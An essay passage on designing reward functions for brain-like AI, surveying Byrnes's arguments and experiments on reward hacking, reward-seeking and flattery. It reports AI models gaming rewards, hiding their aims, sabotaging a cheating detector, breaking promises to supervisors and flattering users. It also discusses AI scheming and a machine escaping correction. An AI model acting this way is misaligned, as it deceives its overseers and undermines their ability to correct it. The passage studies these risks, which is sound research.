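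Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, sees problems with both groups of drives. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. A dislike of human pain has been described, but someone still has to turn that description into code.

Byrnes sketches one way to engineer a drive. People watch the robot's video and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze it inside the cost module. The trained network might give the highest ratings to a room full of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the robot for supplying the drug. The robot might also discover that it likes films of happy people, start editing them, and find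 strange textures that score higher than any real person.

The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any the robot has tried. When the robot searches for the best plan, it will tend to find plans that either one overrates. Engineers could connect LeCun's module to concepts in the robot's world model instead of to raw video. But those concepts keep changing as the robot learns, and the module can't change with them, so the symbol grounding problem returns.

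LeCun might have had a better method in mind, since Byrnes was reconstructing it from a few phrases. LeCun's paper was also an early sketch that treated every component briefly. Byrnes answers that someone designing a new intelligent species shouldn't leave whether it will care about people as a detail to fill in later. LeCun's paper weakens Byrnes's prediction that developers will ignore social drives until they have a working machine. It fits better with a milder prediction, that developers will mention these drives early but won't work out how to build them until later.

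In 2019, Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. That may well be true, but the shop machine resists shutdown without one, only to protect its future income. In 2026, LeCun still had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

Jeff Hawkins expects a copied cortex to be harmless because it would have no goals, and he traces troublesome motives such as greed to the "old brain". Byrnes points out that Hawkins later identifies "we" with the model in the neocortex and describes us as trapped with an ignorant old brain that could ruin our plans for a better future. A model without goals would have no such plans. If the wish for a better future also comes from the old brain, engineers can't keep the noble motives by copying only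 the cortex. They have to design a replacement for the old brain, and the machine's safety depends on that design.

### What the new companies are building

LeCun, Silver and Sutton have all started companies to pursue these ideas. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that the company's world models will predict what happens next and choose the best actions on that basis. The company promises systems that are "controllable and safe", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. A machine needs some standard to choose the best action, and in LeCun's 2022 design the cost module supplied it. The company's early markets, such as industrial process control, may not test that standard very hard, because factory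 work often has a measurable result to reward.

Huang and Lin, investors in Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, describe its planned "superlearner" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. It would discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training and no imitation. It would therefore lack most of the borrowed knowledge in Byrnes's scenario, along with any human habits that might come with it, and its motives would depend even more on its reward. The company was worth $5 billion by September 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Its backers include Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, whose agents are also meant to learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

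These companies do have a commercial reason to study rewards. In *The Reward Problem*, written at Google DeepMind, Mathewson (2024) observes that most reinforcement learning research assumes a meaningful reward is available, and that a person has usually programmed it by hand. He argues that reinforcement learning won't work in the real world if every new setting needs its own handwritten reward. Solving this problem would give companies rewards that suit many tasks, but those rewards wouldn't necessarily include any concern for people.

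### Rewards in plain English

Language-model developers already have a way to reward good conduct without writing a formula for it. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to choose the better of two answers. Developers use these choices to train a second model to score answers, and its scores serve as the reward.

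In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes contrasts this with the next kind of AI, whose reward functions he expects programmers to write in code instead of natural language. The contrast is too sharp, because code can use a language model to judge from a recording whether the machine behaved kindly, much as SIMA 2's developers used Gemini to score the agent's attempts at tasks in games. Anyone who builds a brain-like learner in the next few years will have good judges of this sort at low cost. A hurried team might therefore reward both profit and whatever a language model rates as kind, which is less alarming than Byrnes's bank-balance example.

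Byrnes replies that putting another learned system inside the reward function changes how a machine can cheat but doesn't stop it from cheating. He also thinks language models behave well mainly because they began by imitating people, and he expects that a brain-like machine won't begin that way. A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* thought that the initial imitation supplies many possible behaviours, and that alignment comes mostly from the later training, in which rewards select among them.

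If the reader is right, a written constitution might also help a brain-like machine, provided it has humanlike behaviours to select from. A machine built around a trained language model would have them, but one that began from nothing, like Silver's, would have only the judge's scores to learn from.

### Lying and getting caught

A judge can only score what it detects. Suppose programmers decide to punish lying. They need a detector, D, which equals 1 when it identifies a lie and 0 otherwise, and they write

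reward = benefit of the statement − 10 × D

They might describe this as a penalty for lying, but the same line of code would implement a penalty for getting caught lying, because the detector has no effect on lies it misses.

Suppose a successful lie is worth 2. If the detector catches half of all clumsy lies, a clumsy lie earns 2 − 5 = −3 on average, and the machine learns not to tell them. If it catches only a tenth of subtle lies, a subtle lie earns 2 − 1 = +1, and a machine that can tell the two apart will learn to lie subtly. A better detector would make fewer lies worthwhile, but the machine would still be rewarded for finding those that remained so.

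In a 2025 essay, Byrnes extended this argument to every reward that depends only on a machine's behaviour and its results. He calls these rewards "behaviorist" and thinks they lead to scheming, in which a machine acts cooperative while looking for a chance to do something its makers would never allow. He argues that no overseer catches everything, so training will sometimes reward a successful deception. The machine then learns the general lesson that rules matter only when someone might find out.

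People often feel guilty about lies that nobody discovers. Byrnes believes the brain rewards thoughts as well as actions, so merely imagining a friend's disappointment can feel bad. He calls this part of Approval Reward. Programmers could try to imitate it by making the reward depend on signals from inside the machine's planning system, though the machine might then learn to plan in ways those signals don't reveal.

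Byrnes's argument is weaker on what lesson a machine would draw. If overseers catch nearly every lie early in training, when the machine is still clumsy, it might develop a general dislike of lying before it is clever enough to lie undetected. Many honest adults probably became honest in much the same way. A machine with that dislike might never try the subtle lies that would have taught it that it could get away with lying.

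### Whether a machine would want its reward

Shard theory gives a fuller account of how that could happen. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI alignment researchers, proposed it in 2022 as a theory of human values. They argue that a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When a baby tastes juice, for example, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led the baby to reach for the carton in front of it. With enough repetition, this produces a "shard", a set of learned tendencies that becomes active around juice and favours plans that lead to it. An adult has many shards, which compete and bargain over what to do. The adult wants juice, friends or a tidy garden, and usually doesn't want the reward signal itself. Most people, for example, would refuse an electrode that stimulated their reward circuits for the rest of their lives.

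If this is right, a machine rewarded for profit would not necessarily want the largest possible bank balance. If it earned its early rewards by looking after customers, it might come to value looking after them, and reject a plan to rob them before finding out how profitable robbery is.

Turner and Pope also find the human case encouraging. They agree with Byrnes that most of the brain learns from scratch and that evolution faced the symbol grounding problem, so the innate rewards must be fairly crude. Yet people grow up to care about their grandchildren, strangers in other countries and whales. Crude rewards can therefore produce decent values, at least in a brain that grows up among other people.

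Byrnes accepts much of this, since the learned critic in his model also evaluates a plan before any reward arrives. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though it would trigger a large reward. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward function. Byrnes finds this worrying in a machine because one that could protect its values from its own reward could protect bad values too. If it had already escaped, it would be too late to correct the critic.

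Byrnes also disputes the evidence from humans. If cooperation serves an agent's interests in 95% of situations, he thinks it is a mistake to expect the agent to cooperate in the other 5% out of habit, because a capable learner can tell the two kinds of situation apart. Most people do cooperate in many of those cases, but he attributes this to innate social drives that make kindness and fitting in rewarding in themselves. If he is right, human rewards were never as simple as a rising bank balance, and human behavior is weak evidence of how a machine without these drives would behave.

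Developers could test this disagreement by training agents in a world where honesty is rewarded, then changing the world without telling them so that lying is rewarded more. Shard theory predicts that some agents will stay honest because they avoid the situations that would teach them to lie. Byrnes would expect honesty to disappear, and sooner in agents that are better at noticing exceptions. The agents would have to keep learning throughout, since an agent with fixed weights might stay honest only because it couldn't learn to lie.

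### Empathy as a by-product

Beren Millidge, a neuroscience and AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy might not need a drive of its own. The brain learns to predict rewards from its internal picture of the world. In that picture, "my hand is burning" resembles "her hand is burning", so whatever the brain learns about the first will partly carry over to the second. Seeing someone else get hurt will then feel bad. Millidge suspects that evolution mostly had to restrain this response, for example towards enemies and prey, rather than create it. A machine that learns to predict its rewards might develop something similar without a drive designed to produce it.

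A critic with two features shows how this could work. One feature is present when anybody gets burned, and the other when the victim is the critic's owner. Both start with a weight of zero. Each burn to the owner gives a reward of −10. Both features are present each time, so learning splits that value equally between them, giving each a weight of −5. When the owner sees someone else get burned, only the first feature is present, so the critic predicts −5, which is empathy in Millidge's account.

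But no pain follows, so the critic's prediction was wrong, and learning moves the first weight back towards zero. After enough experience of both kinds of burn, the weights settle at 0 for anybody's burn and −10 for the owner's. Byrnes makes essentially this objection. He thinks a good learning algorithm will notice the difference between self and others, and that the reward function will keep correcting it unless evolution has added something to make other people's pain matter.

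The two-feature critic is much simpler than a brain, and Millidge could answer that real concepts overlap too heavily for the correction ever to be complete. Psychopathic offenders' brain responses rose when researchers asked them to empathise. This fits Millidge's idea that the basic response is common and that other circuits regulate it. It also fits Byrnes's view that psychopaths have the usual drives at very low strength.

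Even if Millidge is right about people, a machine might not get the same benefit. Human bodies burn, starve and tire in similar ways. A machine rewarded only for its own bank balance has no pain to generalise from, and might at most react to other people's financial losses as it does to its own. For his mechanism to have a chance of working, engineers would need to choose rewards that resemble human ones.

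An experiment could put several learning agents in a world where each is penalized only for its own injuries. Researchers would record how each agent's critic values another agent's injury, then keep training long after the agents can tell themselves from one another. If the critics still assign negative value to other agents' injuries, and the agents give up some reward to prevent them, that would strongly support Millidge's explanation, though Byrnes expects the effect to fade.

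### How much culture can supply

Some psychologists think people get most of their social abilities from culture. Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that evolution gave people little more than a friendlier temperament, stronger attention to faces and voices, and a powerful general ability to learn. She thinks children learn the rest from other people, including how to imitate and how to understand minds. She thinks empathy is largely learned too. Parents often mirror a baby's expression, so a distressed baby sees a distressed face and learns to connect the sight with its own feeling.

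If Heyes is right, the missing social drives may be quite simple, and a machine could learn much of the rest from human company or human records. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience and that people are part of that experience. But breeders have spent thousands of years selecting dogs that get on with people, and a wolf raised by hand from its first weeks is still harder to live with than a dog.

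Byrnes replies that learning how people behave is different from wanting to behave that way. Someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns what he wants, that queuing gets it for him, and that nobody minds. This gives the observer no reason to queue unless they already like ice cream or want to fit in. Byrnes adds that people imitate selectively. A teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. He attributes the difference to innate drives that make people care about others' approval.

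Byrnes also doubts that children absorb kindness just because everyone around them takes it for granted. Every society contains people who know how to be cruel or dishonest, so each child has to choose how to behave, and he thinks the choice depends on what the child finds rewarding. Heyes could accept much of this, because her account also begins with a friendlier temperament. They differ over how much that temperament has to contain, which determines whether an engineer would need to write a few simple preferences or reverse-engineer a large part of the hypothalamus.

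Nobody can raise children without social drives to see whether culture alone would teach them to treat people well, but researchers could run a similar test on machines. They could give two identical learners the same books and human companions, and add a simple reward for friendly attention to only one of them. If both came to treat people well when nobody was watching, culture would matter more than Byrnes thinks. If only the learner with the added reward did, a small drive plus culture would be enough to produce good behavior. If neither did, engineers would need to know much more about the drives that human children start with.

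## Experiments and incidents with poorly specified rewards

Nobody has a brain-like learner to test rewards on, but researchers have spent decades testing them on simpler learners. In some early experiments, they used simulated evolution to produce the reward instead of writing it themselves.

### Letting evolution write the reward

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992) describes work that began with the question of whether anything could learn if natural selection was its only feedback. David Ackley and Michael Littman, who worked at the telephone research company Bellcore, placed simulated agents on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. The agents had to eat, stay alive and store enough energy to reproduce.

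According to *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993), each agent had two small neural networks. One chose the agent's moves and changed as the agent learned. The other rated how good the agent's situation was and stayed the same from birth to death. When a move improved the rating, the agent became more likely to repeat it. The rating network was therefore a reward function that no programmer had written. Agents with useful rating networks left more offspring, which inherited those networks with occasional mutations.

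Populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest before dying out. Those that only learned lasted nearly as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. So in this small world, even ratings that evolution had not improved were often good enough to learn from.

In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) point out that the experiment's rating network received direct readings of the agent's health and energy, which determined who died and who reproduced. Evolution therefore hardly had to solve the symbol grounding problem. Batali and Grundy gave their own agents no such readings, in abstract worlds with only 16 possible situations. Some populations still evolved fairly accurate ratings, but with systematic distortions that often improved the agents' behaviour. Similarly, a person who slightly overestimates the danger of cliffs may live longer than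 one who judges it accurately.

In the early generations of Ackley and Littman's runs, nearly all the agents inherited a liking for being near food, because they needed it in order to learn to approach food. Later generations approached food from birth, so agents without the liking ate just as well, and it began to vary from agent to agent. A reward function can thus go wrong unnoticed while something else keeps producing good behaviour. The same could happen to a language model that behaves well because it imitates people. Its developers might not discover a fault in the reward until long training had given the reward more influence.

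Ackley also tried to improve the evolved agents by hand. According to Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, he noticed resources that the most successful agents weren't using and edited their genes so that they would use them. The edited agents did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations stayed so small that Ackley doubted they would last 300 generations. Kelly doesn't say whether Ackley changed the agents' ratings or their behaviour, so this is only a loose parallel to writing drives by hand.

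### The best reward is not the designer's goal

In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward function would make a learner do best by its designer's own measure. They defined the best reward function, r\*, as

r\* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is everything that happens in the lifetime of an agent that learns from r, F(h) is the designer's score for that lifetime, and E is the average over many lifetimes in different worlds. The obvious choice is to use the score itself as the reward. The definition leaves open whether some other reward would produce a higher score.

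To find out, the researchers put an agent in a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of its corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. The designer's score was the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every possible combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes (open, just opened or closed). The reward functions ignored where the agent was. The best one differed from the best that took account only of eating:

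| Situation | Best reward | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, the other already open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |

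The best function rewards the agent for opening a box, before it has eaten anything. It also gives a larger reward for eating when both boxes are open, so the agent learns to run back and forth between them. An agent rewarded only for eating tends to wait beside one box until it closes, which takes ten steps on average. Running to the other box is usually quicker, so the agent that runs between them gets more food.

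In a second version of the experiment, no food appeared for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function again rewarded opening boxes more than other states in which the agent was hungry. The agents played with the boxes during this period, so they already knew where to go when the food arrived. But under some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time and neglected to eat.

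This is a very small world, but it suggests that engineers who start with a reward for profit will add rewards for things that usually lead to profit, such as talking to customers, because they will get better results that way. The machine may then pursue those things even where they don't help the company.

Engineers could also find useful additions without understanding them, just by trying a lot of reward functions. With Byrnes's guess of 2×10^22 operations for training one machine, testing 54,000 would take

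54,000 × 2×10^22 ≈ 1.1×10^27 operations

or about 54 times as much as GPT-4's training. A large company could afford that. But a search scored on profit would keep a drive to be kind when nobody is watching only if it happened to make money.

It is unclear how many additions a more capable machine would need. In another 2010 paper, Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis argued that additions help because the agent is limited, and that an agent that could plan perfectly would do at least as well with the designer's own score as with any other reward. If they are right, a strong learner with a library might need few extra drives, which would support Byrnes's view that the drives needed for competence are easy to write.

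Some of what looks like a drive might also be built into the learning method. Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Breaching the Bottleneck*, had agents reach for a target while their view of it was rotated by an unknown angle. A standard reinforcement learner took more than 3,000 attempts to become good at this. They then let evolution add ways for the network to change its own connections in response to what it observed. The evolved agents learned about 300 times faster and without using the reward at all, so editing the reward would not change their behaviour. However, these agents solved only one narrow kind of problem, whereas the cortex in Byrnes's account is a general learner, and people's behaviour plainly does respond to food and pain.

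### Curiosity and the noisy screen

Curiosity is the drive that engineers have tried hardest to write for themselves. A simple version, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed around 1990, pays an agent for being surprised:

reward = (what the agent predicted − what it then observed)²

An agent in a maze gets little reward for staring at a familiar wall and more for looking round the corner. Once it can predict what is round the corner, it moves on.

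Some things remain surprising forever, which is a problem for an agent rewarded for surprise. In 2018, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Deepak Pathak and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent a remote control that changed the channel at random. The agent couldn't predict the next picture, so it earned more reward each time it pressed the remote. The television drastically slowed agents' progress towards the goal, although some eventually reached it.

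A year earlier, Pathak's group had tried to make a curious agent ignore irrelevant changes, such as leaves moving in the wind. The agent predicted only features of the scene that helped it work out which action it had just taken. This filter failed with the remote control because the agent's actions did affect the picture.

Schmidhuber had already proposed an answer to the general problem in 1991, which was to reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Suppose the agent's error on a noisy screen is 10 today and 10 tomorrow. Rewarding error would give the agent 10 each day, while rewarding improvement would give it nothing. If practice with a new toy reduces the error from 10 to 8, the reward for improvement is 2. Progress is harder to measure than error, though, because a large network improves slowly and unevenly at many things at once.

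Researchers therefore looked for approximations. Later in 2018, Burda and colleagues tested one on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must get past several dangers before scoring any points. DeepMind's best-known Atari program had scored zero in 2015. In the new method, an agent tries to predict the output of a fixed, randomly wired network that takes the screen as input. Its predictions are worse for unfamiliar screens than for familiar ones, so its error measures novelty. The agent scored about 8,000 points on average, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player. It also developed a habit that the researchers called "dancing with skulls". After collecting the points it had learned to get, it stayed near deadly obstacles, because surviving next to one was rare and therefore novel.

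In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It combined short-term and long-term novelty rewards with a controller that learned how much to explore in each game. It needed 78 billion frames to beat the benchmark on the last game, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Another program, Go-Explore, scored more than 43,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, mainly by remembering promising situations and returning to them. Earlier curious agents had therefore fallen short partly because their memory was inadequate.

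An experiment reported in 2020 by Kuno Kim, Megumi Sano and colleagues bears on Byrnes's suspicion that a machine also needs an innate interest in people. Their agent could look around a simulated room at objects that stayed still, moved in regular patterns, moved at random, or acted like animals, for instance by chasing things. When the reward depended on improvement in prediction, the agent spent much of its time watching the animal-like objects, which were hard to predict but possible to learn about. A separate drive to attend to living things may therefore be unnecessary. However, real people are much harder to predict than these programmed objects, and the agent only watched, without learning a language or needing anyone's help.

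The history partly supports Byrnes. Each new version of curiosity took only a modest amount of code, and engineers noticed the failures because the agents got stuck. But good results on one difficult video game came nearly three decades after the first proposals, so "a couple of tries" looks optimistic. Borrowed knowledge wouldn't necessarily have helped with the television. A machine could read all about random noise and still be unable to predict the next picture, so it would keep receiving the simple reward for watching.

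### Taking the reward literally

When a reward is wrong but easy to earn, the agent learns to earn it instead of getting stuck. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but its score was on average about 20% higher than that of human players.

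A reward that depends on human judges can fail too. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand by asking people which of two video clips looked more like grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp the ball.

These agents resemble Byrnes's machine in one important way, because they began without habits copied from people and the reward shaped everything they did. But they were extremely limited. The robot hand had no model of the people watching it, and nothing it learned about camera angles would make it dishonest in other situations. Testing whether cheating on one task leads to misconduct elsewhere requires a system that can do more than one task.

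### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that language models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examines what else a model learns when this kind of cheating is rewarded.

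Researchers took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that meant success, so that the tests never ran. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

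The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behaviour got worse on every test of broader misconduct, although nobody had rewarded it for such misconduct. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half its answers involved private reasoning about how to hide its real aims behind a harmless reply. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and its tools were on average 65% as effective as those from a model that hadn't learned to cheat.

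Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent. The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable because it would help them understand their tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

The reward for cheating was the same with and without permission, so the reward alone can't explain why permission reduced the spread of misconduct. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from human writing that cheating goes with other bad behaviour. In their view, cheating therefore strengthened a generally untrustworthy character, unless the model had permission and was just following instructions.

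If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about a brain-like learner than it first appears. A machine that had never imitated people would have no such characters to switch between, so it might learn to cheat on programming tests without starting to sabotage safety tools. But it also wouldn't have a trustworthy character to fall back on, and giving it permission to cheat might do nothing to limit the damage. Byrnes does expect such a machine to misbehave, but because misconduct itself would earn reward once the machine was capable enough to get away with it. The researchers also gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and picked vulnerable tasks, so the study shows what can happen in production training but not how often.

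### Doing what the grader wants

A model could also learn to choose its actions by predicting what will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intended whenever the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewards the intended behaviour.

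The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks which implied that graders prefer one style of programming and users or developers prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If the grader likes style f in the first copy's documents, then

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses f) − (how often the second copy uses f)

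A copy that ignored both opinions would use f equally often in either case, giving a gap of zero. A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other party. The model had to learn the grader's preference from the documents because a model that reads about it in its instructions may suspect a test.

The researchers applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little across versions, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

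They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were closer together, at 40% and 24%.

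The results also link reward-seeking with cheating. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a much smaller change in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5. The habit seemed less deeply learned in that model. The paper also notes that a model can cheat by applying a learned trick without thinking about rewards.

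This bears on the dispute over whether a machine would want its reward. It is evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend heavily on its beliefs about what gets rewarded, which one might not expect from shard theory. It doesn't show that the models value high scores for their own sake. A model might please the grader to protect some other goal, and the measurement counts both motives as reward-seeking.

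The late version's 9% is also encouraging in one way. If developers could reliably reward honesty, and the model believed that they did, it would mostly keep its promises, though perhaps not where it thought nobody was grading. Most language models stop learning from rewards once they are deployed, so their developers have to worry about how they will behave without grading. A brain-like machine would keep receiving rewards throughout its life, but it might learn to fool its reward function or take control of it. Having read about reinforcement learning, it would also know what weaknesses to look for.

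### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training a model on a wide range of tasks, the usual way to stop it relying on narrow tricks, may encourage it to seek reward instead. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

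A much cruder calculation shows why. Suppose a model gets 20 rounds of practice, and a habit doubles in strength each time it is rewarded. With only one type of task, a trick for that task and a habit of working out what the grader rewards both double 20 times, so their relative strength doesn't change. If the 20 rounds are split evenly among ten types of task, each trick doubles twice and becomes four times as strong. The habit of working out what the grader rewards still doubles 20 times and becomes about a million times as strong. It could start 1,000 times weaker than any of the tricks and finish more than 200 times stronger.

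*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which even a very rare tendency to seek reward can take over if the training is varied enough.

However, the same arithmetic helps any habit that works everywhere. Trying to do what the developers intended would also double 20 times if every grader rewarded it. Variety removes tricks that work only on some tasks, and grading mistakes then favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Each habit's initial strength also matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines "rich-get-richer" effects, in which reinforcement learning amplifies tendencies that a model already has. A language model has a head start in trying to be helpful, because it has imitated people who were trying to help and has usually had further training in helpfulness. A brain-like machine that started from scratch would have no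 such head start, and running a company would give it extremely varied practice.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

The best-known case of a hurried change to a reward is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model had become far too agreeable. It praised terrible business ideas, encouraged people's anger and supported impulsive decisions, including that of a user who said they had stopped taking their medication.

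OpenAI published two explanations over the following week. It had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

A made-up example shows how adding a sensible reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 7 and a flattering one 5, and that 60% of users would approve of the candid answer and 90% of the flattering one. If the new reward is 5 times the approval rate, the candid answer scores 7 + 3 = 10 and the flattering one 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. If it is 10 times the approval rate, the flattering answer wins by 14 to 13, even though nobody decided to reward flattery and the main reward is still higher for the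 candid answer.

The update looked good in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI's release checks didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy, the term researchers use for this kind of flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the measurements were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

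The episode fits Byrnes's prediction about developers fairly well. People with good intentions and a large budget released a model trained on a reward that was easy to collect, and overruled a vague human worry because the numbers looked fine. The debugging loop also worked, as he expects it to for now, because flattery is easy to see, around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the model did nothing to prevent its own withdrawal.

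This incident is weaker evidence of how a crude reward would shape a machine from the beginning. The thumbs-up reward pushed a model that already had a polite, humanlike character towards a worse version of that character. If the same reward had been the main influence on a learner with no such character, the learner could have got approval by deceiving or pressuring people as well as by talking agreeably.

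### Training that carries over

Good behaviour can spread as well. *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026 by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, describes attempts to improve older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in a test made of fictional dilemmas. The most direct approach, training a model on cases like those in the test, improved its score but not its conduct in separate audits. The researchers also trained a model to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Although the model did not face the dilemmas itself in this training, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero.

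Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to act and why. The results suggest that explaining a value to a model can generalise better than drilling the behaviour. They also weaken any claim that training can only teach a model to pass a particular test. However, a model that had become good at recognising what its examiners wanted might also do well on many different tests. To find out whether a model had learned the values or only learned to recognise what examiners wanted, researchers would have to combine this approach with something like Højmark's measurement.

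The method works only if what a learner reads changes its character. This happens with language models because they learn by predicting text, including text about how an assistant behaves. If Byrnes is right that learning how people behave is different from wanting to behave that way, a brain-like machine could study the same stories without coming to care about anyone. Its concern for people would then have to come from the reward function.

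## Neuroscience evidence on how human social drives work

The human reward function makes most people care about others, but neuroscientists don't know how it works. The main difficulty, called the symbol grounding problem, is that innate circuits have to react to concepts a person learns only later. Adam Marblestone gave an example while recording a podcast with Patel. He said that if he described one of Yann LeCun's theories badly and then imagined LeCun listening, he would feel ashamed and want to hide, although evolution could not have built knowledge of podcasts or LeCun into his genome.

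In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes compares hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you're cute with hearing from Jun that Fang thinks you're cute. The two thoughts can produce very different feelings, but their location in the cortex doesn't distinguish them because both draw on the same kinds of information.

Even if the brain learns the connection, its learning algorithm needs some signal that shows when it is right. Byrnes concedes in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) that there may be no solution, in which case the cortex doesn't learn from scratch after all.

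### From a spider to the word "spider"

His proposed solution starts with crude innate detectors in the brainstem, like the one that makes a mouse flee from an expanding dark blob. They make mistakes. A spider detector will also react to a centipede and will miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still. Byrnes thinks similar detectors react to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk, and that any of them can switch on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.)

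Gongchen Yu, Richard Krauzlis and colleagues reported in 2024 that neurons in the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. In monkeys the difference appeared within 40 milliseconds, before the face areas of the cortex respond. When the researchers blocked the main route from the eyes to the visual cortex, these neurons almost stopped responding to anything the monkeys were shown. So although the neurons look like the detector Byrnes needs, in adults they seem to depend on the cortex that the detector is supposed to train. They might still work without the cortex in newborns, which the researchers didn't test.

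The next step is a learned predictor, which Marblestone explained with a flinch. When something skitters towards a person, an innate circuit makes them flinch. A group of neurons in the amygdala then learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just beforehand:

error = what the body did − what the predictor expected

Suppose the predictor outputs 0.2 and the person flinches, which counts as 1. The error is 0.8, so the predictor strengthens its links from the concepts that were active, such as cobwebs, the cellar and spiders. Patel asked how this could make someone react to a spider they had only heard about. Marblestone answered that the predictor's inputs include abstract concepts, and the word "spider" activates many of the same concepts. In Byrnes's version, a strong enough prediction can set off the reaction by itself.

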